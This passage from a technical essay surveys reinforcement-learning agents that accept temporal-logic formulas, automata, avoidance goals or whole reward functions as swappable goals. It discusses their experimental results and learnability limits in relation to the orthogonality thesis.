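The agent could handle goals much longer than those it had trained on. In LetterWorld, it trained on sequences of at most three items, but it succeeded 98% of the time both at reaching 12 letters in order and on a formula whose automaton had 656 states. Its success rate fell to 82% on a much shorter formula, which required it to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth and then go to a seventh. A goal's difficulty depended more on the layout of the letters than on the length of the formula.

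For goals about repetition, Jackermeier and Abate counted how many rounds the agent completed per attempt. On the goal of visiting blue and green repeatedly in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averaged 4.2 rounds and GCRL-LTL averaged 3.1. On one recurring goal in LetterWorld, DeepLTL averaged 17.8 and GCRL-LTL averaged 6.7. LTL2Action cannot pursue such goals because its formula never becomes "true", so it never gets a reward.

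These results are good evidence that a single policy can keep working at many different unending goals. A sceptic who thinks that capable agents can only have goals they can complete would need another explanation for them. But a few rounds in a short attempt are weaker evidence that the agent pursues *endless* repetition. Because the program repeats the loop only a fixed number of times, the agent plans a limited number of rounds ahead. Suppose it has enough fuel for ten rounds and could spend half of it on a solar panel that would power it forever. An agent that plans only two rounds ahead has no reason to build the panel until it has too little fuel left to do so. The device that always set a goal of one more paperclip had the same weakness.

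A formula's automaton can also become too large to build. In the worst case, its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and DeepLTL has to search all of it for successful paths. Abate and colleagues construct only the automaton states that the agent enters. Each of these states comes with formulas that describe what remains to be done, and the policy takes those formulas as its input, which removes the need to search for a path. They report that this works for goals too complex for earlier methods.

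### Policies that take an automaton as the goal

Users can also skip the logic and supply a finite automaton, which is much like a flow chart. The main obstacle is that a small change to an automaton can completely change the goal. For example, if one arrow from "blue done" leads to "finished" instead of "failed", a forbidden cell becomes the destination. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore trained one network to interpret automata and another to act.

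The first network learned in an artificial environment with no space to move through. At each step the agent chose a symbol, such as a letter or a colour, and the automaton responded as if the agent had just reached that symbol. The training automata began as reach-avoid sequences, and random changes to some of their arrows then made the goals more varied. The first network was then fixed, and a policy learned to act on its output in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. In LetterWorld, the policies achieved more than 95% of the goals drawn from the training distribution. Without the first stage, they barely learned the task.

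A user could also ask for several automata to finish together. The first network trained on at most five at once, but it succeeded nearly 100% of the time with ten in the artificial environment. In a comparison by Jackermeier and Abate, this method and DeepLTL had similar success rates on smaller goals in ZoneEnv, but on two goals with automata of 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL succeeded 92% and 94% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for this method.

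Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2025) prove that if an algorithm can reliably learn ordinary tasks, it can also learn to pursue every automaton in a finite collection. The number of poor decisions it makes while learning is at most a polynomial function of quantities that include the number of states multiplied by the number of automata. But the number of automata can be enormous. With 12 symbols and ten automaton states, two of which are final, there are 10⁹⁶ ways to draw the arrows, though many of these describe the same goal. In practice, the agent has to generalise from a tiny sample. The researchers also present a training method that, if it finds the best solution, gives two automata the same internal representation exactly when they describe the same goal. In tests, the network never confused two different goals, even when their automata had up to 20 states and those in training had at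 most ten.

### Events that happen together

DeepLTL has more difficulty when many propositions can be true at once. Suppose the propositions are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the agent can make progress whenever *a* is true and *c* is false. DeepLTL receives this condition as a list of four combinations: *a* alone, *a* with *b*, *a* with *d*, and *a* with both *b* and *d*. The list gets longer as propositions are added, and it doesn't mark *b* and *d* as irrelevant.

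*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) replaced such lists with short formulas like "*a* and not *c*". In its tests, the agent moves as a white king on a chessboard, and a proposition such as "queen" is true on the queen's square and on every square the queen attacks. On seven groups of goals that the agent could finish, the new method succeeded 74% to 99% of the time, and DeepLTL 67% to 99%. The difference was larger on two groups of harder goals that are never finished, where the new method averaged 86% and 77%, and DeepLTL 40% and 36%. But these averages varied widely between training runs, and DeepLTL did slightly better on a third group of never-finished goals.

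A later paper with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), used a simulated warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. In one test, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and then had to achieve combinations of three. The new agent, StructLTL, succeeded on 77% to 97% of attempts, depending on the goal, while DeepLTL succeeded on 4% to 78%. An agent that has learned to carry a crate and to enter a region can thus combine the two in a new goal, so its goal space is larger than the set of combinations it trained on.

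### Goals beyond the logic

LTL cannot express some simple goals about time. One is "be in blue at every even step", where the robot may go anywhere on odd steps. The formula "blue now, and always, if blue, then blue again two steps later" is too strict, because if the robot happens to be in blue on step 1, it must also be there on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

An automaton can handle this goal easily by switching between an "even" and an "odd" state at each step and failing if the robot is outside blue on an even step. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the similar example of pressing a light switch an even number of times. Because DeepLTL works from an automaton, it can pursue such goals if the user supplies the automaton directly. It succeeded 96% of the time when the goal was to reach blue after an even number of visits to green, and yellow after an even number of visits to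 magenta.

Finite automata also cannot express some goals, such as "finish with exactly as many visits to blue as to green". Suppose an automaton with *n* states could express this goal. The robot can visit blue 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* times, which gives *n* + 1 cases but only *n* states, so two different numbers of visits, *i* and *j*, must lead to the same state. If the robot then visits green *i* times, the automaton must accept after *i* visits to blue and reject after *j*, which is impossible because it was in the same state in both cases before the visits to green.

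A program with a counter solves the problem, and so does a larger automaton if the number of visits is limited. With at most 1,000 visits to each colour, the difference between the two counts lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so 2,001 automaton states can track it. All real agents have finite memory, but a more intelligent agent could still hold this goal. It would only need more memory than these experiments provide. The pi machine also needs ever more memory as it checks more digits. A finite automaton could track its progress only if a label identified each correct new digit.

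Like goal sets, formulas and automata of this kind only distinguish success from failure. They can forbid touching yellow before green, but they cannot express a preference for touching yellow as few times as possible.

### What target-state agents could already do

DeepLTL's designers trained it on sequences, so its success shows that a wider goal space can be built. Neither DeepLTL nor the other agents described so far show that agents trained on target states already had goals about sequences and repetition. For example, one could not expect the robot arm from the hindsight relabeling experiments to follow a formula.

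GCRL-LTL comes closer to testing what target-state agents can do. According to Jackermeier and Abate, it learns policies that each make a single proposition true, such as "the robot is in blue", and a planner then uses the automaton to choose their order. The policies have learned only to reach places, yet the combined system succeeded on at least 82% of attempts at every goal in the LetterWorld and ZoneEnv comparisons. It could also pursue goals that are never finished. If the agent is the whole system rather than just its network, as Armstrong's argument about combined systems suggests, target-state skills and a simple memory are enough to produce an agent with many temporally extended goals.

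The arrangement works less well when how the agent reaches one target affects the next. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. They compared StructLTL, which takes later steps into account, with GenZ-LTL, which pursues one step at a time.

| Goals in the modified ZoneEnv | StructLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Five that need little planning ahead | 93–99% | 92–100% |
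| Three that need the agent to plan ahead | 92–94% | 49–65% |

Target states could still be suitable goals for each step despite these failures. A planner that understood the purple zones could set an ordinary target-state goal such as "in blue, with the green zones still there". In a world without chance, a planner could direct a robot through any achievable finite sequence of events by naming one state after another. But much of the intelligence required would then be in the planner, and the robot's skill at reaching states would be little evidence about whether the planner could have other goals.

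Which agent came first matters less for the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis requires only one capable agent for each goal. DeepLTL's policy uses the same weights whether its goal is to reach 12 letters in order or to keep visiting two colours forever. Including agents like DeepLTL therefore strengthens the fourth premise of the argument from goal-conditioned agents, which is that their goals are varied enough to stand for final goals in general. This support comes from their training on sequences, so it does not extend to agents that have only had target states as goals.

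The labelling function still restricts all these goals. DeepLTL, StructLTL and the automaton-conditioned policies all need this function to identify correctly whether the robot is in blue or holding a crate. Yalcinkaya and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and Giuri and colleagues note that the function may be unknown when an agent sees the world through a camera.

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti et al., 2026) showed that an agent can learn the labels. The agent sees a picture of a grid containing objects such as an egg, a pickaxe, a door and lava. It gets a formula that uses these words but isn't told which object each word refers to. If it succeeds at "egg, then pickaxe, then door, never touching lava", it must have passed the three objects in that order, so the reward gives indirect evidence of which object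 is which. Practice on many formulas provided enough of this evidence for the agent to perform almost as well as one with the correct labels, including on new formulas.

This removes the need for someone to supply the labels, but only for goals that can be settled in a finite number of steps and facts that are visible in a single image. The designer still chooses the list of propositions. An agent trained with labels for eggs and lava can combine them in infinitely many sequences, but it cannot be given a goal about paperclips unless the list includes them.

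## Goals of keeping something true or never letting it happen

A *maintenance goal* is to keep some condition true, such as keeping a lamp on. An *avoidance goal* is to never let some condition become true, such as never falling off a ledge. One can restate either kind as the other, since keeping the lamp on means never letting it go off, and in linear temporal logic (LTL) both have the form "always *p*". A robot that must avoid yellow until it reaches green can finish its task, but one that must avoid yellow forever never reaches a state in which it has finished.

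### What a finite record can settle

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives LTL formulas for three standard control problems. In Mountain-Car, a car must eventually reach a goal. In Cart-Pole, a pole on a moving cart must always stay up. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, a pendulum must eventually stay up forever. The last row of the table adds a version of Cart-Pole with a time limit.

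| Goal | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car eventually reaches the goal | yes | no |
| The pole always stays up | no | yes |
| The pendulum eventually stays up forever | no | no |
| The pole stays up for 100 steps | yes | yes |

A recording that shows the car at its goal proves that it succeeded, whatever the car does next. A recording of a million steps without an arrival doesn't prove that it failed, because the car might arrive on the following step. For the pole's goal of "always up", one fall proves failure, but no number of steps without a fall can prove success.

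Someone who knows the environment can conclude more than the recording shows. If a platform has high walls, nobody needs to watch a robot forever to be sure that it won't fall off. But a learning agent starts without this knowledge and has only finite records to learn from.

Suppose a robot can stand on a ledge, where it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, or on a platform, where it cannot fall unless it jumps off. Its chance of going *n* steps on the ledge without falling is 0.99ⁿ.

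| Number of steps | Chance of surviving on the ledge | Chance of surviving on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

Over ten steps, the ledge is only slightly worse than the platform, but with no time limit, a robot that stays on the ledge is certain to fall.

### Hindsight relabeling for things that did not happen

An attempt that ends in cell (2,5) is a complete example of reaching that cell, whatever happens later, but an attempt without a fall is an example of avoiding a fall only for as long as the attempt lasted. If every attempt lasts ten steps, 90% of attempts on the ledge and all attempts on the platform count as successes, so a learner needs many attempts to find out that the ledge is dangerous.

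Within this limit, hindsight relabeling can still teach avoidance. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) trained a model called RADT on recordings of random actions. The method treats the last state of each recording as the goal, as usual, and then makes two copies of the recording. One copy lists regions the agent never entered and marks the attempt as a success at avoiding them. The other lists regions the agent did enter and marks the attempt as a failure. Both copies contain the same states and actions, so the mark depends only on which regions are listed. A user can then give the trained model a goal and any number of forbidden regions without retraining it.

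In one test of RADT, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point without passing through a box. The box was not solid, so only the policy could keep the arm out. With boxes of the largest size used in training, the arm reached its goal in 98.9% of attempts and spent 4.9% of its steps inside the box. When the box was one and a half times as wide, the arm spent 40.9% of its steps inside. The best competing method spent 45.7% there, even after retraining for the wider box. RADT can therefore accept new avoidance goals, but it is far from reliable on the harder ones.

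Li and Zitnik also tried the method on a simulation of mouse heart cells, where the model had to steer a cell to a target state while avoiding a forbidden one. From one starting point, it avoided the forbidden state completely by taking longer routes. From another, every route passed through the forbidden state, and the model reduced the number of steps the cell spent there. That is sensible, but under a strict "never" goal it is no better than staying longer, because a single visit already counts as failure.

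### Avoidance as the smallest chance of reaching

Let B be a set of bad states. Every attempt either enters B at some point or never does, so for any policy the chance of never entering B is 1 minus the chance of entering it. The best policy for avoiding B is therefore the one with the smallest chance of entering it:

best chance of never entering B = 1 − smallest achievable chance of entering B.

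An agent trained to reach B learns the *largest* achievable chance of entering it. Adding a chute to the example shows how little this helps. A robot in the chute slides to the bottom and falls, whatever it does. A robot on the ledge can step across to the platform, with the usual 1% risk during that step.

| Where the robot is | Largest achievable chance of falling | Smallest achievable chance of falling | Best chance of never falling |
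|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ledge | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Chute | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that is trying to fall can always jump, so the largest chance of falling is 1 everywhere. That value can't be used to tell a safe place from a hopeless one.

Discounting can make the estimates misleading. If the chute takes 20 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of falling is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, when the robot is in the chute. It is 0.9 when the robot is on the platform, where it can jump off in one step. If a designer reused these estimates to send the robot wherever falling had the lowest value, the robot would go into the chute.

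An agent can learn the smallest chance of reaching B from the same kind of experience, since the environment responds the same way whether the agent wants to reach B or avoid it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the rewards are closely related too. If a designer scores an endless attempt by its average reward per step, the goal of reaching B needs a reward of 0 before the agent arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. Replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* gives the rewards for avoiding B, which are 1 at every step until the agent enters B and 0 afterwards.

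A goal of avoiding something can also be restated as a goal of reaching something. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) describes a standard result that, for every goal LTL can express, the best chance of achieving the goal equals the best chance of reaching a state from which the agent can be certain of achieving it. From the ledge, the robot's best chance of never falling is 0.99, which is its chance of getting to the platform. A user who knows this can give a target-state agent the goal "be on the platform", as long as the agent stays there once it arrives.

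This gives some support to the view that any preference can be rewritten as a target state. But the right target depends on the environment as well as the preference. If an engineer puts a secure railing on the ledge, the ledge becomes safe and belongs in the goal set, although the owner's wish that the robot never fall hasn't changed. Somebody has to work out which states are safe before the target-state agent can do anything useful, and working that out is a large part of the skill that avoidance requires.

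### Adding a deadline

A goal of keeping something true becomes an ordinary target-state goal when it has a time limit. Suppose the robot on the 25-cell floor has to keep the lamp on for 100 steps. The designer adds a clock to the state, and a marker that records whether the lamp has ever been off. Without the marker, the robot could switch the lamp off and still reach the target by switching it on again just before the end. There are at most 50 × 101 × 2 = 10,100 states, and the target is any state in which the clock shows 100 and the lamp has never been off. Hindsight relabeling works normally here, because an attempt that kept the lamp on for 60 steps fully achieves the 60-step goal.

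However, the deadline can change what the robot should do. Suppose the robot can no longer step from the ledge to the platform and has to jump, and that it falls in 20% of jumps. If it must never fall, it should jump, because it will eventually fall if it stays on the ledge. If it only has to survive for a fixed time, it should stay on the ledge for any deadline up to 22 steps, because its chance of surviving there for 22 steps is 0.99²², slightly more than the 0.8 chance of surviving the jump. If the risk on the ledge were 0.1% per step, it should stay for any deadline up to 223 steps. A user who doesn't know the risk can't tell how long a deadline must be to produce the same behaviour as "never".

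A discounted penalty for falling has the same weakness. With a penalty of 1 and γ at 0.9, the expected penalty is about 0.08 for staying on the ledge and 0.18 for jumping, so the robot stays. It will jump only if γ is above about 0.96, or above 0.996 if the risk of staying is 0.1%. Alur and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In some environments, whatever discounted rewards the designer chooses, some transition probabilities will make the agent prefer a policy that is not the best one for the goal. This is true for goals of reaching a state as well as goals of avoiding one, even if the rewards can depend on the whole history.

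### Worst-case safety values

A different training objective can address the problem more directly. Let *h* be positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The *worst-case safety value* of a policy is the largest *h* the agent encounters from now on. If this value is zero or less, the agent never enters a forbidden state.

For example, suppose a robot has to stay at least one metre from an edge, and *h* is 1 minus its distance in metres.

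| Path | Distances from the edge | Values of *h* | Sum of *h* | Largest *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1.5, 2 | −2, −0.5, −1 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 3, 0.8, 4 | −2, 0.2, −3 | −4.8 | 0.2 |

Path B breaks the rule at its second point. An agent that minimised the sum would still choose B, because its last point is so far from the edge. An agent that minimises the largest value chooses A, since no amount of later safety can make up for a violation. In a world without chance, the best achievable value V follows a simple recursion:

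V(state) = the larger of *h*(state) and the smallest V among the states the agent can move to next.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains how engineers use such values in a *safety filter*, which checks another policy's actions and changes them as little as possible when they would make a failure unavoidable. *AnySafe* (2025) adapts such a filter to new constraints while the robot is running. Engineers can thus add an avoidance goal to an agent that has learned only to reach places. If the policy and filter together count as the agent, it has both goals.

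Learning algorithms often need discounting to converge, but discounting doesn't have to make them overestimate what an agent can safely do. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a discounted equation to find the states from which an agent can reach its target safely. The equation may leave out some of these states, but it never includes a state from which the agent cannot reach its target safely. Under mild assumptions, it leaves out fewer as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

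### GenZ-LTL

GenZ-LTL did poorly in the modified ZoneEnv when it had to plan ahead, but it is much better at avoidance. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) trained it on *reach-avoid subgoals*, which are like single steps from DeepLTL's reach-avoid sequences. The policy maximises its reward for reaching the target while keeping its worst-case safety value at or below zero. If a violation is unavoidable, the policy tries to minimise it.

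When a user supplies a formula, the program builds an automaton, as DeepLTL does, and lists the subgoals that would lead to the next stage. It chooses the one with the best balance of expected reward and safety. If the agent takes much longer than any subgoal took at the end of training, the program tries another. This rule is necessarily a guess, because we can't tell from a finite record that the agent would never have reached the first subgoal.

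The program also simplifies the policy's input. If the subgoal is to reach green while avoiding yellow and magenta, the policy receives one set of distances to green and another to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction. It doesn't need colour information, so it can treat "reach blue, avoid green" as the same kind of problem.

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL on six goals that are never finished. Each attempt lasted up to ten times as long as in training, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. The table shows how often the agents touched something they were supposed to avoid forever.

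| Goal | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three goals in LetterWorld | 0% | 4–9% | 18–30% |
| Keep visiting blue and green, never touch yellow or magenta | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, never touch magenta | 3% | 38% | 40% |
| Get to yellow and stay there, never touch the other colours | 3% | 13% | 14% |

Avoiding violations did not slow GenZ-LTL down. When the goal was to visit blue and green, it averaged 55 rounds per attempt without a violation, while each of the other agents averaged 30. Guo and colleagues also tested a version without the simplified sensing. It was still safer than DeepLTL, which suggests that the training objective accounts for part of the improvement.

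The last goal in the table is a real maintenance goal, because the robot has to stay in yellow forever. In attempts without a violation, the robot stayed in yellow for the final 8,136 steps on average with GenZ-LTL, 7,337 with DeepLTL and 5,584 with GCRL-LTL.

These tests of "never" are still finite. If an agent has a 7% chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps and the risk stays constant, it has about a 52% chance in 100,000 steps. DeepLTL's 39% would rise to more than 99%. The perfect scores in LetterWorld have the same limitation because they come from 500 attempts at each goal. An agent that failed once in every 200 attempts on average would still have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 500.

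### Limits on what an agent can learn

Learning to avoid a state is, in one important sense, as hard as learning to reach one, even though no finite record can show that avoidance has succeeded.

Yang and colleagues showed that a learner can be guaranteed a nearly optimal policy only for goals whose success or failure is decided within a fixed number of steps. This kind of guarantee is called a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"). The result applies to both kinds of goal, and in the table of control problems, only "up for 100 steps" qualifies.

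The proof uses two nearly identical environments. In each, the robot starts in a room with a red button and a blue button. In the first environment, each press of the red button has a small chance *p* of sending the robot to a good room forever, and each press of the blue button has the same chance of sending it to a bad room forever. Otherwise, pressing a button does nothing. The second environment swaps the buttons. Whether the goal is "eventually reach the good room" or "never enter the bad room", repeatedly pressing one button is certain to succeed and repeatedly pressing the other is certain to fail. The robot has no evidence about which button is which until it leaves the starting room.

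To keep its chance of choosing badly at or below δ, the robot needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − *p*)

presses. With δ at 10%, this is 161 presses if *p* is 1%, 1,609 if *p* is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Since *p* could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms and found that they needed more experience as *p* became smaller.

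Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for avoidance goals in general, because a tiny change in a probability can change which policy is best. If the ledge carries no risk, the robot should stay there rather than make a jump that fails 20% of the time. If the risk is one in a billion per step, a robot that stays is certain to fall eventually, so it should jump. The robot could not reliably distinguish these two ledges with any practical amount of experience.

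Ordinary goal-conditioned agents avoid the problem by pursuing a slightly different goal. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that these agents' training discounts late arrivals, so they learn something closer to "reach the target soon" than to "reach it eventually". A designer can make avoidance goals learnable in the same way by adding a deadline.

Extra knowledge can also make a guarantee possible. An algorithm that knows the smallest transition probability in the environment can have one for reaching goals, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) provides one for all LTL goals that relies on a measure of how quickly a policy achieves the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm for reaching goals needs no such knowledge. In successive stages, it guesses that the smallest probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. They proved that,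 with probability 1, there is a stage after which it produces only optimal policies. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so nobody running the algorithm can be sure it has reached that stage.

### Whether these goals break the argument

Maintenance and avoidance goals are not counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis. The policy "go to the platform and stay there" is simple, and any agent that knows its surroundings can follow it. The learning theorems show limits on what training can guarantee in an unknown environment, and those limits apply to "eventually reach the good room" as much as to "never enter the bad room". The theorems give no reason to think that intelligence is more compatible with one kind of goal than the other.

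These goals restrict which experiments can support the argument from goal-conditioned agents. An agent that has learned only to reach states has learned the largest achievable chance of entering each one. Knowing that chance is little help in staying out, so the agent's success is weak evidence about avoidance. Agents like GenZ-LTL and RADT provide better evidence, because their designers trained them to avoid things, and the same weights then handled new combinations of things to reach and avoid. The argument still holds, but it needs agents trained with a different objective.

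There is even less evidence for goals of keeping something true than for goals of reaching something. Every subgoal in GenZ-LTL's training included something to reach, so none was only to prevent something. Even the goal of staying in yellow required getting there first.

A stricter limit is that these goals can't rank options that are all certain to fail eventually. Suppose there is no safe platform, only the ledge with a 1% risk per step and another with a 0.001% risk. A robot can expect to last about 100 steps on the first and 100,000 on the second, but its chance of never falling is zero on both. A robot whose only goal is never to fall therefore has no reason to prefer the safer ledge. Almost everything in the real world carries some risk, so most people who say "never" would want the robot to last as long as possible, which is a graded goal.

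## Agents that accept any reward function, and what that generality costs

Some agents accept a whole reward function as their goal and pursue it without retraining. For example, a designer can give a robot on a dangerous ledge a reward of 1 for every step without a fall, so that its goal is to last as long as possible. Agents trained on target states cannot take this goal as an input, and DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL accept only goals that succeed or fail. If every agent with a swappable goal had these limits, a sceptic could say that swapping works only because the goals are so simple. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) treats goal-reaching as a narrow case of pursuing a reward function, in which the reward is 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else.

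### Counting future visits

These agents learn to predict which states a policy will visit. The *successor measure* of a policy is the discounted number of visits it will make to each state. For a robot that starts in state s, the count for state g is

M(s, g) = Pr(s₀ = g) + γ Pr(s₁ = g) + γ² Pr(s₂ = g) + …

where sₜ is the robot's state after t steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot on the 25-cell floor starts in (1,1), goes north three times and east twice, and then stays in (3,4).

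| Cell | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (2,4) | (3,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 5.905 |

The value of this policy for any reward function r is the sum of M(s, g) × r(g) over all states g. If the owner gives 1 for each step in (3,4) and 0.5 for each step in (1,1), the value is 5.905 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.405. If the owner instead gives 1 for each step in (3,4) and subtracts 3 for each step in (1,4), where the floor is wet, the value is 5.905 − 3 × 0.729 = 3.718. The robot doesn't have to walk the route again for either calculation.

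*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, the value is the count for that state. So a fixed policy's value under any reward function is a weighted sum of its values for single target states.

### Why the best policies do not add up

An agent trained on target states has learned the best value any policy can achieve for each target, and different targets may need different policies. In the factory example, the best chance of making half a million paperclips (worth 0.5) is 1.0, and the best chance of making a million (worth 1) is 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0, but the best action is worth only 0.6, because no single action offers both chances.

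The mistake can also change what an agent does. Suppose one door leads to a fork with a prize worth 1 on each branch, and the robot has time to collect only one of them. Another door leads to a prize worth 1.5. A robot that adds up its best values for each prize will value the fork at 2, so it will go there and collect 1 instead of 1.5.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, give the similar example of going to the nearer of two equally good targets. They note that an agent trained to reach target states cannot later take on this task or maximise a graded reward.

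### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier solve this by learning visit counts for a large family of policies, one for each possible goal. A list of numbers, z, represents each goal.

1. The program collects records of the agent moving around, without any rewards.
2. A *backward* network turns each state g into a list of numbers, B(g). A *forward* network takes the current state s, an action a and a goal z, and produces a list of the same length, F(s, a, z).
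3. Training adjusts both networks until the product F(s, a, z)·B(g), found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, gives the discounted visits to g if the agent takes action a and then pursues z. (The program divides the visits by how common g is in the records.)
4. An agent pursuing z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.
5. When a user supplies a reward function, the program sets z to the average of r(g) × B(g) over the recorded states. If the goal is a single target state, z is just B(g).

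With this choice of z, the agent in step 4 maximises the sum, over all states, of its predicted visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. This sum is the value of taking the action and then continuing with the same policy. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own true values is optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that, if training is perfect, the method finds an optimal policy for every bounded reward function.

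The method also avoids the mistake at the fork. To combine two targets, the program adds their B lists, which gives a new z with its own policy and visit counts. Those counts cannot include both prizes, so the program values the fork at 1 and the robot goes for the prize worth 1.5.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With long enough lists, it reached target states about as often as agents trained only to reach targets, and in Ms. Pacman it learned faster than an agent with hindsight relabeling. The same trained networks then handled tasks the researchers specified afterwards, such as going to the nearer of two targets. To make an agent avoid forbidden places on the way to a target, they subtracted a multiple of the B lists for those places. This penalizes each visit, so the goal is graded rather than a strict prohibition.

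### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers now call agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*. They are meant to provide a nearly optimal policy for a wide class of reward functions without further learning, according to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, an agent that controls a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. A user can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to copy. Its training combined forward-backward representations with about 29 hours of recorded human movement, which pushed its policies towards similar movements. The table compares it with agents retrained for each task and with Goal-TD3, a goal-conditioned agent that cannot take reward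 functions.

| Test | Meta Motivo | Retrained for each task | Goal-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward functions | 152 | 250 | – |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 48% | 98% | 44% |
| Closeness to the pose over time (1 is best) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Success at copying new movements | 83% | 94% | 91% |

Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as the retrained agents, which is good evidence that one set of weights can pursue many graded goals skillfully. It also reached poses about as well as Goal-TD3, which accepts only target states, so accepting reward functions did not make it worse at reaching targets. Both fell far short of an agent trained for a single pose. The large loss in performance in this experiment therefore came from having many possible goals, and there is no sign that including graded goals reduced performance more than including target states did.

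Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, using the same kind of learned features for a goal-conditioned agent and for an agent that accepts reward functions. They tested both on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, each with a target to reach. The goal-conditioned agent succeeded 37.7% of the time. The other agent, which received each target as a reward function, succeeded 31.1% of the time with the standard way of calculating z and 39.1% with a new one. The goal-conditioned agent was still better at some of the manipulation tasks.

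Behavioural foundation models also work on physical robots. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid with a single policy that followed rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height. Adding two reward functions together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. It could also move between poses and copy dances, and it got up after people pulled it to the ground.

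However, the version for the real robot fell furthest short on reward functions. Li and colleagues compared it with an idealised version that had complete information about a simulated body with fixed physics. The practical version was 2.5% worse at copying movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at earning rewards. They suggested that the shortfall on rewards was partly because many of the rewards were zero in most states, so small errors lost a lot of reward. They also suspected that varying the physics during training had made the calculation of z less reliable.

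All these reward functions depend on the state at one moment, so although Meta Motivo's goals are graded, they cannot depend on what happened earlier. DeepLTL's goals depend on the order of events but are not graded.

### Rewards that a short list of numbers cannot carry

A list of numbers can lose information about the goal. Suppose a corridor has four cells that appear equally often in the records, and B has only one entry, −1 for cells 1 and 2 and +1 for cells 3 and 4.

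| Reward function | z | What the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in cells 3 and 4 | 0.5 | it should go right |
| 1 in cell 4 only | 0.25 | it should go right |
| 1 in cell 4 and −1 in cell 3 | 0 | nothing |

Multiplying z by a positive number does not change the best policy, so the first two goals produce the same behaviour. A robot that should be in cell 4 may therefore stop in cell 3. Touati and Ollivier saw this in a maze, where an agent with lists of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal. In the last row, the user has a clear preference but the agent receives no goal because, as Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

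Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, worked out how long the lists must be to avoid this. To represent every reward function exactly, the lists need at least as many entries as there are combinations of a state and an action. That is 250 for the small floor with a lamp, and no finite number is enough if positions vary continuously. With shorter lists, the agent's estimates can always be wrong by any amount for some reward functions. Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, found that short lists approximate the full successor measure poorly but can describe it well if one leaves out the first few steps. This fits the blurring in the maze, because an agent needs precise information about the next few steps to stop in the right cell.

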